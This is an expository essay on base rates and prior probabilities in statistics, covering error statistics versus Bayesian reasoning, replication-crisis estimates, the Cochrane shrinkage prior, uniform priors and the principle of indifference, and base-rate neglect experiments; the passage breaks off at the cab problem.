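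Dethier supports Mayo with an example about a lottery. John buys a ticket and decides to believe that it lost if more than 10,000 tickets were sold. If they were, his belief is at least 99.99% likely to be true. But he would have believed the same thing if he had won, so many philosophers would deny that he *knows* he lost. This problem shows up in the error probabilities, because his rule is as likely to call a ticket a loser if it won as if it lost. A court that convicts all 25 prisoners because 24 of them attacked a guard makes the same mistake. Dethier concludes that error probabilities measure something necessary for knowledge, and that Achinstein's premise, that a high posterior is what we care about, still needs a defence.

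The lottery example is a good reason to want more than a high posterior, but not to do without one. A company that can afford to develop only one of twenty drugs needs to know how likely each one is to work, even if it has tested them all equally severely. So a modest version of Achinstein's complaint is correct, namely that we need more than error probabilities.

### Isaac and the urns

Mayo also has an example meant to embarrass Bayesians. Isaac lives in Fewready, where 1 student in 1,000 is ready for college, and he passes a test that fails 5% of ready students and passes 5% of unready ones. If his prior is the town's rate, his probability of being ready is still only 1.9%. Mayo contrasts him with a student from Fewdeficient, where most students are ready. If the rate there is 999 in 1,000, a student who fails the test is still 98% likely to be ready, far more likely than Isaac, who passed.

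In Error Statistics' *Comedy hour at the Bayesian (epistemology) retreat*, Mayo calls the step from the town's rate to Isaac's probability "fallacious probabilistic instantiation". On this view, 1 in 1,000 is the probability that a randomly drawn student is ready, not the probability that Isaac is. Achinstein agreed that the step is a fallacy if probabilities are frequencies. But he used probabilities to measure how much reason we have to believe something, and for these he allowed the step, provided Isaac was chosen at random.

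Dethier adds that where people live in the United States is often a good guide to their race, because of a long history of segregation. It is disturbing if this information can outweigh Isaac's own score so completely that he has no reason to take the test.

The example has two weaknesses. First, the town's rate outweighs one passed test, but more evidence could overcome it. If Isaac passed three such tests with independent errors, his probability of being ready would be 87%. Second, as Tom Passin, a reader of Mayo's blog, pointed out, Isaac probably took the test because he thought he was ready. The rate for all students in Fewready is then the wrong prior for him, just as the town's 1% was wrong for the clinic's patients. A college may still have good reasons of fairness to ignore where applicants live when it sets an admissions rule, but those reasons don't settle the probability that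 an applicant is ready.

Dethier thinks Isaac's case won't persuade anyone who isn't already sympathetic. Statisticians who choose methods to suit the problem will ask how often such cases arise in science, and committed Bayesians will say that a bad prior is a bad input and not a fault in Bayes' rule.

Mayo's objection is more convincing for hypotheses than for students. To give "this drug lowers blood pressure" a base rate, we have to imagine drawing it from an urn of hypotheses, but we could choose an urn of hypotheses about all drugs, about drugs of the same chemical type or about drugs that one company has tested. The John Smith example has the same problem. Mayo also asks why a field in which almost everything is related to everything else should get an advantage, since even hypotheses that took little thought would start with a high prior.

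But Mayo allows that such priors may be appropriate in high-throughput screening, where machines test very large numbers of compounds or genes. In screening, the list of hypotheses is definite, and researchers treat each one as a generic draw from it and aim to avoid wasting time on false leads. Whether such priors suit other research therefore depends largely on how closely that research resembles screening.

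### The replication crisis as a base-rate problem

Many published findings fail when other researchers repeat the study. Scientists at the biotechnology firm Amgen tried to confirm 53 prominent findings in preclinical cancer research and succeeded with 6. The philosopher Alexander Bird argued in 2021 that our surprise at such failures is a base-rate fallacy. If only 1% of tested hypotheses are true, then even with 80% power and no misconduct, 86% of significant results are false. Bird thinks biomedical hypotheses have low priors because biological theories are less complete and less well supported than those in physics, and because many of these hypotheses come from intuition or unsystematic observation.

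Autzen first objects that a single prior doesn't suit every biomedical hypothesis. By 1971, five studies with about 300 patients had given good evidence that antibiotics prevent complications after colon surgery. Anyone who tested this hypothesis again in 1980 should have started with a high prior. Autzen compares Bird's single prior to using the HIV rate for all British men, 2.3 per 1,000, as the prior for a gay man in London, when the rate for gay and bisexual men in London is 135 per 1,000.

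Bird could reply that the 1% is an average, which is all he needs to explain an average rate of failure. Autzen answers that someone would then have to find out how common each kind of hypothesis is in the literature and work out the average, which Bird hasn't done.

Autzen's second objection is that the simple model leaves out bias, such as running several analyses and publishing only the one that worked. A US government institute funded trials of ways to prevent heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 57% found a benefit. Of the 25 published afterwards, when researchers had to register their plans in advance, only 8% did. Registration doesn't change whether a treatment works, so a low prior can't explain why registration would lower the share of trials that find a benefit. But other things may also have changed around 2000, and 8% of 25 is only two trials.

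These figures also show how easily bias can distort an estimated base rate. Miller and Ulrich (2019), in *The quest for an optimal alpha*, give a formula for estimating the base rate of true effects from the share of studies that are significant:

base rate = (share significant − false positive rate) / (power − false positive rate)

With 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, the earlier trials imply that 69% of the treatments worked, and the later ones imply 4%.

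The usual alternative is to estimate the base rate from the results of replication projects. Ulrich and Miller (2020), in *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability*, report estimates of 20% for cognitive psychology, where about half of the results replicated, and 9% for social psychology, where fewer than 30% did. Other analyses of replication rates and of prediction markets gave about 10%.

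To see where such numbers come from, suppose that half of a field's significant results replicate. This is close to the 49% of 164 social science studies in the SCORE project, a figure quoted in Assistant Village Idiot's *Replication* (2026). Suppose also that the replications have 90% power and a 5% false positive rate. If s is the share of the original findings that are true, then 0.9s + 0.05(1 − s) = 0.5, so s is 53%. The odds that an original finding is true are therefore 9 to 8. Dividing by the original study's likelihood ratio gives the odds before that study:

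- If the original studies had 80% power, the ratio is 16 and the base rate is 7%.
- If they had 36% power, the median in a large survey that Ulrich and Miller cite, the ratio is 7.2 and the base rate is 14%.
- If flexible analysis raised the false positive rate to 20% and the power to 60%, the ratio is 3 and the base rate is 27%.

So researchers can count the replications, but the base rate also depends on assumptions about the original studies, which are much harder to check.

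Ulrich and Miller disagree with Autzen about how much bias matters. They argue that selective reporting makes false positives more common but also makes true effects easier to find, and that these partly cancel. Their formula for the replication rate is

[π × w₁ × w₂ + (1 − π) × a₁ × a₂] / [π × w₁ + (1 − π) × a₁]

where π is the base rate, w₁ and w₂ are the power of the original study and the replication, and a₁ and a₂ are their false positive rates. With a base rate of 10%, original power of 36% and replication power of 90%, it gives 43%. If researchers run up to two studies and publish only a significant one, the rate falls to 39%. If they run up to eight, it falls to 26%. Raising the base rate to 50%, with honest reporting, gives 80%. The base rate does have the larger effect here, but "little effect" is true only if researchers stop after a few tries.

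A good base-rate estimate for a field may not suit a particular hypothesis in it. Miller and Ulrich suggest that experienced researchers estimate a base rate from their own past studies. A researcher whose studies have 55% power and give significant results half the time has been testing true hypotheses about 90% of the time. If the field's overall rate is 10%, this researcher's next hypothesis has two very different base rates. The personal one is probably the better guide, as long as the next idea came about in the same way as the earlier ones.

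### A prior from 23,551 trials

All these estimates divide hypotheses into true and false, but a drug can also work slightly or very well. In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2021) instead estimated how the sizes of treatment effects vary, using the main result from each of 23,551 randomised trials in the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, a large collection of evidence on medical treatments. Senn also criticised Jeffreys's practice of putting half of the prior on an effect of exactly zero.

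A trial's z-value is its estimated effect divided by the estimate's standard error. Its signal-to-noise ratio is the true effect, which nobody observes, divided by the same standard error. The z-value equals the signal-to-noise ratio plus a chance error with a standard deviation of 1. The spread of z-values across the trials is therefore the spread of the true ratios plus a known amount of noise. Van Zwet and colleagues subtracted that noise to estimate the spread of the true ratios.

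The z-values fit a mixture of four bell curves, all centred on zero. The first four columns of the table describe the curves. The last two show the results of using each curve as a prior for the earlier blood pressure trial, which found a fall of 2 mmHg with a standard error of 1 (z = 2, P = 0.046).

| Curve | Share of trials | Standard deviation of z | Standard deviation of the true ratio | Average true fall (mmHg) | Probability of no fall or a rise |
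|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 1.17 | 0.61 | 0.5 | 15% |
| 2 | 31% | 1.74 | 1.42 | 1.3 | 5% |
| 3 | 30% | 2.38 | 2.16 | 1.6 | 3% |
| 4 | 7% | 5.73 | 5.64 | 1.9 | 2% |
| All four | 100% | | | 1.3 | 7% |

To get the last row, we weight each curve by its share of trials and by how well it predicts a z-value of 2. The best estimate of the fall then shrinks towards zero, from 2 mmHg to 1.3. The probability that the drug doesn't lower blood pressure is 7%, compared with 2.3% for a prior spread evenly from −10 to +10 and 52% for a prior with half its weight on exactly zero. Of the three figures, only the Cochrane one comes from data on other treatments.

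van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2023), in *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*, used the same mixture to describe what typically follows from a given P value. If we pick a Cochrane trial at random and its P value is between 0.01 and 0.05, there is a 50% probability that the trial overestimates the effect by at least 56%. The 95% confidence interval contains the true effect only 90% of the time. The estimate has the right direction 95% of the time, but an identical second trial has only a 37% chance of a significant result in the same direction.

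The last two figures matter for Bird's argument because they show that low replication rates don't require a low base rate of true hypotheses. No treatment in the fitted mixture has an effect of exactly zero, so every "there is an effect" hypothesis is true, yet most results in this range would fail to replicate because the trials have low power (the median is 13%). Some treatments in the narrowest curve may do nothing, since data like these can't distinguish a zero effect from a tiny one. But the 10% estimates from replication projects assume a sharp division between real effects and none, and these trials can be fitted without one.

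Replication projects use larger samples than the original studies, which should raise their power. But if a sample is chosen to give 90% power assuming the original estimate is right, and that estimate is 56% too high, the real power is only about 55%.

### What makes a new trial a member of the class

The Cochrane prior is the best reply to the claim that scientific hypotheses don't have a population. It comes from a definite list of trials, the data determine its shape, and the likelihoods describe the same trials. It is close to a base-rate prior for a trial picked at random from the database, but most people who want a prior have a particular new trial in mind.

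van Zwet and colleagues say that their figures also hold for trials that are "exchangeable" with those in the database, meaning that we have no reason beforehand to expect a particular trial's statistical properties to differ from those of a random one. The database isn't a random sample of all trials, since a trial's inclusion largely depends on whether somebody took an interest in the treatment. van Zwet (2022), in a set of slides, puts the condition more bluntly. To use the prior for one trial, we have to ignore "all distinguishing features".

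Van Zwet and colleagues illustrate this with ANDROMEDA-SHOCK, a trial of two ways to guide the treatment of patients with septic shock. The death rate was 25% lower with the new method, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance, and the investigators concluded that the method did not reduce deaths. Using the Cochrane prior, van Zwet and colleagues shrank the estimated reduction to about 16% and put the probability that the method helps at 91%. They used no information about the disease, the patients or the number of people in the trial. A separate Bayesian analysis of the trial reached a similar conclusion, which is reassuring, but this is only one case.

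The table above shows roughly how much the choice of class could matter. The blood pressure result would leave a 15% chance that the drug doesn't help if the trials in some branch of medicine resembled curve 1, and a 3% chance if they resembled curve 3. The prior for a homeopathic pill should be no more optimistic than curve 1. A drug that has done well in several earlier trials should get a more optimistic prior than the database as a whole provides.

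Trial size is harder to allow for. Quadrupling the number of patients halves the standard error, which doubles the signal-to-noise ratio for the same drug. But planners often run large trials because they expect a small effect, so it isn't obvious that large trials should have higher ratios.

van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) conceded in a preprint of their paper that both sides might reject exchangeability. A frequentist may prefer to think of a trial as one of infinitely many repetitions of itself, and a Bayesian may want to use more specific knowledge than a very broad average. They suggested that a Bayesian could still use the broad prior as a check. Someone with good reasons for optimism can treat its probability of success as a lower bound, and someone with reasons for pessimism can treat it as an upper bound. That seems the right use for it when there is no good narrower class.

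Publication bias also affects which trials are in the reference class. If trials with disappointing results are less likely to reach the database, the trials in it look more successful than trials in general. van Zwet and colleagues therefore think the true power is probably even lower than 13%. A new trial that will be published whatever its results comes from a less promising population than the one in the database.

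Later work has tried to check and extend the prior. *Evaluating a shrinkage estimator for the treatment effect in clinical trials* uses the database's grouping of trials of the same treatment into meta-analyses, and again finds that estimates from significant trials are considerably overoptimistic. van Zwet, Więcek and Gelman (2024), in *Meta-analysis with a single study*, used 1,635 of these meta-analyses to estimate how much a treatment's effect varies between studies. A single trial can't reveal this variation, so a doctor who relies on one trial will be too confident about what the treatment does elsewhere. A new trial then belongs to two classes, the trials of its own treatment and the trials in the whole database.

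In a note to Error Statistics' *A Blizzard of Power Puzzles Replicate in Meta-Research* (2026), Mayo mocked researchers who generate a "superpopulation of treatments" and regard the one at hand as a random sample from it. Mayo named nobody, but the description fits the Cochrane prior. Andrew Gelman, who worked on the 2023 paper, had already argued in Statistical Modeling's *Understanding p-values* (2024) that we can calculate what a P value implies if there is no effect, or average over an estimated population of effects. He considers both calculations valid and sees no need to choose between them. Gelman is right that they answer different questions, but Mayo questions whether the second answer applies to one treatment. That depends on exchangeability, which the calculation assumes.

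The 2023 paper warns against applying its numbers directly to other fields. *The Power of Science* (Wang, Bartoš and colleagues, 2026) studied statistical power in five disciplines, and its findings suggest that the replication crisis is worse in some than in others. Psychologists and economists would therefore need databases of their own. Such a database would help little with a hypothesis unlike anything in it, such as that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, so the prior would have to come from something other than a list of similar cases.

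## Equal priors when nothing has been counted

When nobody has a list of similar cases, as with the asteroid, people often give every possibility the same probability. Statisticians call this a uniform or flat prior. It follows from the principle of indifference, which says to treat possibilities as equally probable when there is no reason to favour one over another. The French mathematician Laplace used this rule over 200 years ago. Most people who use it present it as an assumption. Llewelyn makes the stronger claim that a uniform prior is the correct base rate whenever we reason from a random sample, even if nobody has counted anything.

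### The 101 boxes

Llewelyn (2019) imagines 101 regions, in which the proportion of people with a genetic marker is 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%. The regions have very different populations, and each has a box with one record card per inhabitant. For each region, assistants draw a card at random from the box, copy it, put the original back, and repeat this until they have made 100,000 copies. The copies fill 101 new boxes of 100,000 cards each. The proportion of cards showing the marker is practically the same in each new box as in its region.

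A scientist then receives one of the new boxes, the "mystery box", without knowing which region it came from, and can look at only a small sample, say 99 cards. According to Llewelyn, each of the 101 boxes has a prior probability of 1/101, or 0.0099, because they all hold the same number of cards. Equal priors cancel out of Bayes' rule, so the result depends only on the sample. If 50 of the 99 cards show the marker, the most probable proportions are 50% and 51%, each with a probability of about 8%.

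The boxes stand for the results a study might reach if it continued for a very long time. Every result would come from the same large number of observations, and Llewelyn concludes that the results are equally probable "by definition".

### Where the equality comes from

The scientist's chance of receiving a box depends on how the box is chosen, not on how many cards it holds. If an official draws one of 101 labels from a hat, each box has a probability of 1/101, even if one holds ten cards and another holds a million. If the official instead picks a random inhabitant of the country and hands over the box for that person's region, the boxes for more populous regions are more probable, although every box holds 100,000 cards.

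This choice can change the conclusion. In the earlier example with only two candidates, the 43% box and the 59% box, equal priors and a draw of 50 in 99 gave the 43% box a probability of 58%. If the official hands over the 59% box nine times out of ten, the same draw gives the 43% box a probability of 13%.

Equal numbers of observations don't make results equally probable, even if Llewelyn's boxes are only an illustration and the real argument is about the possible results of one very long study. If we toss an ordinary coin 100,000 times, the result will almost certainly be between 49% and 51% heads. A uniform prior over the 101 whole percentages gives 49%, 50% and 51% a total probability of about 3%. Someone who starts from that prior and sees 8 heads in 10 tosses should expect 75% heads in the long run, although an ordinary coin will give about 50%.

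It is also unclear which results should be equally probable. A study of three cards, each with or without the marker, has eight possible sequences but only four possible totals (0, 1, 2 or 3 markers). If the sequences are equally probable, the probability of three markers is 1/8. If the totals are equally probable, it is 1/4. After two cards with the marker, the probability that the third also has it is 1/2 under equal sequences and 3/4 under equal totals, so only someone who uses equal totals learns from the first two cards. According to Franklin's *Resurrecting Logical Probability* (2001), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap "famously agonised" over this choice. Llewelyn's prior makes the totals equally probable, but the number of cards in the boxes is no reason to do so.

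Llewelyn's account also gives two answers to one question. A scientist who draws from a region's original box should allow for the sizes of the regions, but one who draws from the 100,000-card copy should use a prior of 1/101. Llewelyn accepts that the two posteriors differ for small samples and says they converge as the sample grows. But a region's two boxes have the same proportion of markers, so a draw of 50 in 99 is equally strong evidence from either. If the official chose the region in the same way both times, the probability that it is the 48% region must also be the same.

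The 2017 paper gives another reason to ignore the regions' sizes: a growing sample approaches the true proportion equally fast in a large region and a small one. That is true once the region is fixed, but to infer the region from a small sample, we also need to know how probable each region was before sampling. So 1/101 is a real base rate if the official drew the region from a hat, and otherwise it is an assumption about the official.

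### A P value as a probability

The earlier trial found an average fall in blood pressure of 2 mmHg with a standard error of 1. That fall is two standard errors from zero, so the one-sided P value, which counts only falls of 2 mmHg or more, is 0.023.

With a uniform prior, the posterior for the true fall is a bell curve centred on 2 mmHg with a standard deviation of 1. Zero is again two standard deviations from the centre, so the probability that the true fall is zero or less is also 0.023. The P value therefore equals the probability that the true fall is zero or less, although a P value isn't normally the probability of any hypothesis.

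Statisticians have long known that a uniform prior makes the P value and the posterior probability equal. Llewelyn's new claim is that this prior isn't an assumption. The two numbers match exactly only when the curves are symmetrical. For example, if 45 of 100 people have the marker, the P value against a true proportion of 40% is 0.179, while the posterior probability that the proportion is 40% or less is 0.175.

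A uniform prior over all possible blood pressure changes has a problem, because infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to 1. Llewelyn's 2024 paper has this problem because it took the universal set to be all rational numbers. In 2025, Llewelyn avoided it by dividing the range from −4 to +8 mmHg into 1,199 bins, each 0.01 mmHg wide, and giving each bin a prior of 0.00083.

This fixes the arithmetic, but we still have to choose the range. The range from −4 to +8 is centred on the trial's own result of 2 mmHg, and two-thirds of it lies above zero, so taken literally it implies a 67% prior probability that the drug lowers blood pressure. A range from −100 to +100 would imply 50%. The posterior is 0.023 in both cases, because the trial practically rules out the distant bins.

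### Predicting replications

Llewelyn's main evidence for the uniform prior is that a model using it seems to predict how often studies replicate. Suppose a trial finds a fall of 1.96 mmHg with a standard error of 1, which is just statistically significant. Another team repeats it with the same number of patients. The model then works as follows:

1. With a uniform prior, the true fall has a bell curve centred on 1.96 with a standard deviation of 1.
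2. The new result will vary around the true fall, also with a standard deviation of 1.
3. The two variances add up to 2, so the new result has a bell curve centred on 1.96 with a standard deviation of √2, or 1.414.
4. The replication succeeds if the new result is at least 1.96 × 1.414 = 2.77 mmHg. The probability of this is 28.3%.

In general, if the original result is z standard errors from zero, the predicted success rate is

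Φ(z/√2 − 1.96)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

Llewelyn compares this formula with two sets of data. The first is from the Open Science Collaboration, a large project that repeated psychology experiments. Its 97 original studies had an average two-sided P value of 0.028. Of the repeats, 35 (36.1%) were significant, and the formula predicts 34.2%. The second set is the replication rates that van Zwet and colleagues estimated from the Cochrane trials. The last column of the table keeps the uniform prior but counts a replication as successful if its own result is significant in the usual way.

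| Two-sided P value of the first trial | Cochrane estimate | Llewelyn's formula | Uniform prior, usual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% | 7% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 21% | 41% |
| 0.05 | 29% | 28% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 44% | 45% | 67% |
| 0.001 | 64% | 64% | 83% |

The fit is very close for P values of 0.1 and below, but it depends on a mistake in step 4. A new trial with a standard error of 1 is significant if it finds a fall of at least 1.96 mmHg, not 2.77. A fall of 2.77 has a one-sided P value of 0.003, far below the usual threshold of 0.025. With the usual threshold, the uniform prior predicts a 50% success rate, because the new result is as likely to be above 1.96 as below it.

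Llewelyn defends the higher threshold by arguing that the usual method counts the new trial's variation twice. But researchers judge a finished trial's significance by its own standard error, whatever anyone predicted beforehand.

The problem is visible in a very large replication. With a nearly infinite number of patients, the standard error is practically zero, so the new trial will be significant in the same direction whenever the true fall is above zero. The uniform prior gives this a probability of 97.5%. Two formulas in Llewelyn's paper, one for a significant replication and one for a replication in the same direction, describe the same event when the trial is this large, but the first gives 50% and the second gives 97.5%.

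The table is therefore evidence against the uniform prior, which really predicts 50% where the Cochrane estimate is 29%. That estimate is also a calculation rather than a count of repeated trials. The four-curve Cochrane prior from the previous section gives 29% with the usual threshold of 1.96 because it puts more probability on true effects near zero. Llewelyn's higher threshold happens to lower the prediction by about as much as the Cochrane prior does.

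Other problems also make the match with the psychology data weak evidence. The formula assumes that the repeats had the same sample sizes as the originals, but the project used larger samples for many of the repeats. Llewelyn applied the formula to the average P value, which isn't the same as averaging the predictions for each study. For example, P values of 0.001 and 0.055 average 0.028, but the formula gives the two studies success rates of 64% and 27%, an average of 46%. In 2019, Llewelyn gave the probability of repeating a just-significant result as 50%, and suggested that imperfect methods could lower it to about 16%.

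The threshold also affects how many patients researchers recruit. A conventional calculation gives 205 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of 1.96 mmHg, if patients' results have a standard deviation of 10. Llewelyn recommends 409, to allow for uncertainty about the true fall. The same reasoning gives about 258 with the usual threshold.

### Length or area

Suppose a factory makes metal squares, and all we know is that their sides are at most 1 metre long. If every length is equally probable, the probability that a square's side is under half a metre is 1/2. But we could instead treat every area from 0 to 1 square metre as equally probable. A side under half a metre means an area under a quarter of a square metre, so the probability is now 1/4. The principle of indifference therefore gives two different answers from the same information.

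The same thing can happen with a genetic marker. Some traits appear only in people who inherit a gene variant from both parents. If people choose partners without regard to the gene, the share of people with the trait is the square of the variant's share of all copies of the gene. A geneticist who considers every value of the variant's share equally probable starts with a 50% probability that less than a quarter of people have the trait, while Llewelyn's equal boxes give about 25%.

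If none of the first 10 people has the trait, the geneticist's prior gives an expected share of 4% and the equal boxes give 8%. If 50 of 99 people have it, the two priors give 50.2% and 50.5%. So the choice of scale can double an estimate from a small sample but makes little difference for a larger one.

Yan, Mills and colleagues (2026), in *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms*, show that Bayes' rule doesn't cause this problem, since it gives the same posterior on both scales when the prior is converted correctly from one to the other. But a prior that is uniform on one scale is usually not uniform on the other. For example, a uniform prior over the squares' side lengths puts half of the probability on the smallest quarter of the range of areas.

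As Hájek argued about the classical account of probability, choosing the equally possible cases is itself a reference class problem. A universal set with no data in it has the same problem, because whoever lists its members must first choose what to list, such as lengths or areas.

### The best case for indifference

Franklin defends the view that evidence supports a hypothesis to an objective degree, and thinks that critics conclude too much from examples like the squares. Length and area may both be sensible scales, but the hundredth power of the length isn't. Spreading the probability evenly on that scale would give a 63% probability that a square's side is over 99 centimetres. We can rule out some priors by argument even if we can't find a single correct one.

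Franklin also uses the economist John Maynard Keynes's idea of the "weight" of a probability. A coin that merely looks symmetrical and a coin that has landed heads in about 500 of 1,000 throws both have a 1/2 probability of landing heads, but the second figure has far more evidence behind it. New data quickly overcome a prior of low weight, so people can disagree about it without much harm. This is a good reply for the trait after 99 people, but not after 10. Franklin concedes that the prior can dominate when measurements are scarce, as when a physicist estimates an isotope's half-life from the decay of one atom. In that case the prior can't even be uniform, because a half-life has no upper limit.

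Franklin's defence usefully distinguishes having no reason to prefer one possibility from having a reason not to prefer any. We have a reason not to prefer any face of a carefully weighed die that tumbles many times, because we know that the tumbling evens out whatever might have favoured one face. Drawing the boxes' labels from a hat gives us a similar reason not to prefer any box. If we know nothing about how the official picks a box, we only lack a reason to prefer one, which is a much weaker basis for a prior of 1/101.

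Symmetry between two possibilities can be enough to support a conclusion, even without a complete set of equal priors. In *T.N.T. Management v. Brooks*, two drivers died in a head-on collision on a straight road, and there were no witnesses. The first driver's widow had to show that the second driver was probably negligent. The evidence was the same for both men, so "only the first was negligent" and "only the second was negligent" are equally probable. If each has a probability of 40% and both men were negligent in the other 20% of cases, the second driver was negligent with a probability of 60%. The three possibilities don't need a probability of a third each. The argument works for any figures that keep the symmetry, as long as it is more probable that both men were negligent than that neither was. The same reasoning shows that the first driver was probably negligent too, and Franklin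 accepts that the evidence has little weight.

Franklin also describes a betting argument. An opponent will hide a bean in one of three boxes after hearing the odds we offer on each. The safest choice is a probability of 1/3 for each box, because the opponent can exploit any other odds. The same argument would justify 1/101 for the mystery box if the official were trying to beat us. But it only shows how to limit our losses against an opponent, and most natural quantities don't depend on what we expect them to be.

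Fiorillo, Choi and Gómez-Ramírez (2025) go further in defending equal priors. In *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence*, they argue that every probability comes from counting indivisible possibilities equally, and that unequal probabilities appear only when we group these possibilities. For example, an unknown playing card is an ace with probability 4/52 and a face card with probability 12/52, because the groups have different sizes. To deal with infinite sets, they allow infinitely small probabilities that add up to 1, which would make Llewelyn's finite bins unnecessary.

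On this view the hard part is listing the possibilities, which are known for a pack of cards but not for the effects of a new drug. Fiorillo and colleagues accept that someone who distinguishes only "the sun will rise tomorrow" and "it won't" gets a probability of 1/2 for each, but they think the fault is in the list, not in the rule of equal probabilities. The angles of a triangle are a harder case. If one angle is equally likely to be anything from 0° to 180°, its average is 90°. This can't be true of all three angles, because their averages would add up to 270° instead of 180°. Fiorillo and colleagues suggest spreading the probability evenly over all combinations of the three angles. But this gives one answer for the angles at the corners and another for the angles at the centre, and they leave the solution to future work.

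### Priors that are not flat

The blood pressure result changes if we replace the uniform prior. Suppose the prior for the drug's true effect is instead a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 mmHg. The prior and the trial are then equally precise, so the posterior is centred halfway between them, at 1 mmHg, with a standard deviation of 0.71. Zero is 1.41 standard deviations below the centre, so the probability that the drug doesn't lower blood pressure rises from 0.023 to 0.079.

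The table repeats this for wider and narrower priors. The middle column gives the prior probability that the drug raises or lowers blood pressure by more than 10 mmHg.

| Standard deviation of the prior (mmHg) | Prior probability of a change over 10 mmHg | Posterior probability that the drug doesn't lower blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | practically 0% | 18.6% |
| 1 | practically 0% | 7.9% |
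| 2 | practically 0% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 32% | 2.3% |
| 100 | 92% | 2.3% |

A flat prior does little harm if drugs of this kind often change blood pressure by 4 mmHg or more, since it gives 2.3% where a prior based on those effects gives 2.6%. It is misleading if their effects are usually smaller than the trial's standard error.

The bottom row illustrates an objection by the biostatistician Frank Harrell (2024), who measures effects in units of the standard deviation of the raw data. On this scale, a difference of 1 is large and 3 is very large. If the prior is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation above 4.45, an effect larger than 3 in either direction is more probable than a smaller one. A flat prior makes such an effect practically certain. In the blood pressure trial, where patients' results have a standard deviation of 10 mmHg, an effect that large would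 be a change of more than 30 mmHg. Harrell points out that even without data on a treatment, we can rule out some effects, because most treatments don't cure everyone.

Gelman objects that flat priors lead to overconfident conclusions. His example is a study in which 56% of the children of the most attractive parents were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. After allowing for the number of comparisons the researcher could have made, the two-sided P value was about 0.2. With a flat prior, there is a 90% probability that attractive parents really have more daughters. But factors such as ethnicity and the mother's age change the proportion of girls by less than half a percentage point, so a true difference of several points is very unlikely. With a prior that reflects this, Gelman puts that probability at about 60%.

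He also asks what would happen if everyone routinely used flat priors. An estimate one standard error from zero is about what chance produces when there is no effect. With a flat prior, such an estimate always gives odds of about 5 to 1 that the true effect is in the observed direction, compared with about 3 to 1 under the Cochrane prior.

A reader of Gelman's blog objected that 90% correctly summarizes what the survey shows on its own, and looks wrong only because we know other things about sex ratios. That is a fair description of the calculation, but people who read "90% probability" will take it as advice about what to believe. When another reader asked what it would mean to believe the 90%, Gelman answered that he wouldn't bet on it at 9 to 1, and that claims like this one are true less than 90% of the time.

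### The flat prior as a limit

Gelman prefers an approach he credits to the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and Charles Poole, who use prior information to bound the posterior probability. If the prior is symmetrical around zero and has a single peak there, the one-sided P value is the lowest possible probability that the true effect is in the opposite direction to the estimate. In the table above, for example, no such prior gives less than 2.3%.

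We can see why by starting with priors that spread the probability evenly over a range around zero. For the blood pressure trial, a range from −1 to +1 mmHg gives a 13.6% probability that the drug doesn't lower blood pressure, and a range from −3 to +3 gives 2.7%. Wider ranges bring the probability closer to 2.3% but never below it. We can build any symmetrical prior with a single peak by stacking even ranges of different widths. Its posterior probability is a weighted average of theirs, so it can't be below 2.3% either.

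This use of the flat prior is much more modest, because nobody has to believe that huge effects are as probable as small ones. Someone who reads that the chance of no benefit is at least 2.3% still has to judge how much larger it is, and for a homeopathic pill it could be more than 50%.

Llewelyn recommends something similar for a different reason. The trial may have had a biased design, or its authors may have reported only their best results, so the 97.7% probability that the drug works is an upper limit until someone has ruled out these faults. As an upper limit, Llewelyn's number is the same as the bound, so the dispute about whether uniform priors are base rates makes little practical difference.

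The bound doesn't hold for every prior. If earlier trials suggest that the drug lowers blood pressure by about 2 mmHg, the prior might be a bell curve centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 1. After the new trial, the probability that the drug doesn't lower blood pressure is then only 0.2%, about a tenth of the supposed minimum.

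## Judging whether someone has neglected a base rate

People who ignore a base rate and answer from the evidence alone are in effect using a flat prior. Psychologists call this habit "base-rate neglect" or the "base-rate fallacy". Since the early 1970s, they have studied it by giving people a base rate and some evidence about one case, asking for a probability, and comparing their answer with the one from Bayes' rule. The comparison assumes that the stated base rate should have been the person's prior, which isn't always fair.

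### Engineers and lawyers

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, told 171 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 100 successful professionals. They told 85 of the participants that the hundred consisted of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other 86 that it consisted of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly chosen at random from the hundred, and judged how likely each person described was to be an engineer. One described Jack, a careful, conservative man of 45 who had no interest in politics and liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

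With this design, we don't need to know how strongly an interest in mathematical puzzles suggests that someone is an engineer. That likelihood ratio is the same for both groups, so it cancels when we compare their posterior odds. The prior odds of being an engineer are 70 to 30 in one group and 30 to 70 in the other, so the posterior odds should differ by a factor of 5.44. If a description gets a 50% probability of engineer in the group with fewer engineers, it should get 84% in the other group.

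The average answers were 50% and 55%, whose odds differ by a factor of only about 1.2. When given no description of the person, the two groups correctly answered 30% and 70%.

One description was of Dick, a 30-year-old married man of high ability whose colleagues liked him. Kahneman and Tversky wrote it to give no information about his profession, so the right answers were again 30% and 70%, but the median answer was 50% in both groups. They concluded that people judge by "representativeness", meaning how closely a person resembles the stereotype, and that even an uninformative description leads them to ignore the base rate.

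In an experiment from the same paper, 114 psychology graduate students read about Tom W., a tidy, unsociable student with a taste for corny puns. More than 95% thought he was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, although other participants had estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students. The description came from a type of personality test, and the graduate students' median estimate was that such tests would identify the right field only 23% of the time, so trust in the description can't explain their judgment.

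Tversky and Kahneman later wrote in *Judgment under Uncertainty* that the two groups judging engineers and lawyers gave "essentially the same" answers. That is slightly too strong, because the five-point gap between the groups was statistically significant. People used the base rate, but far too little by this standard.

### The cab problem

In a city, 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night, and a witness says it was Blue. A court tests the witness and finds that he identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Blue?

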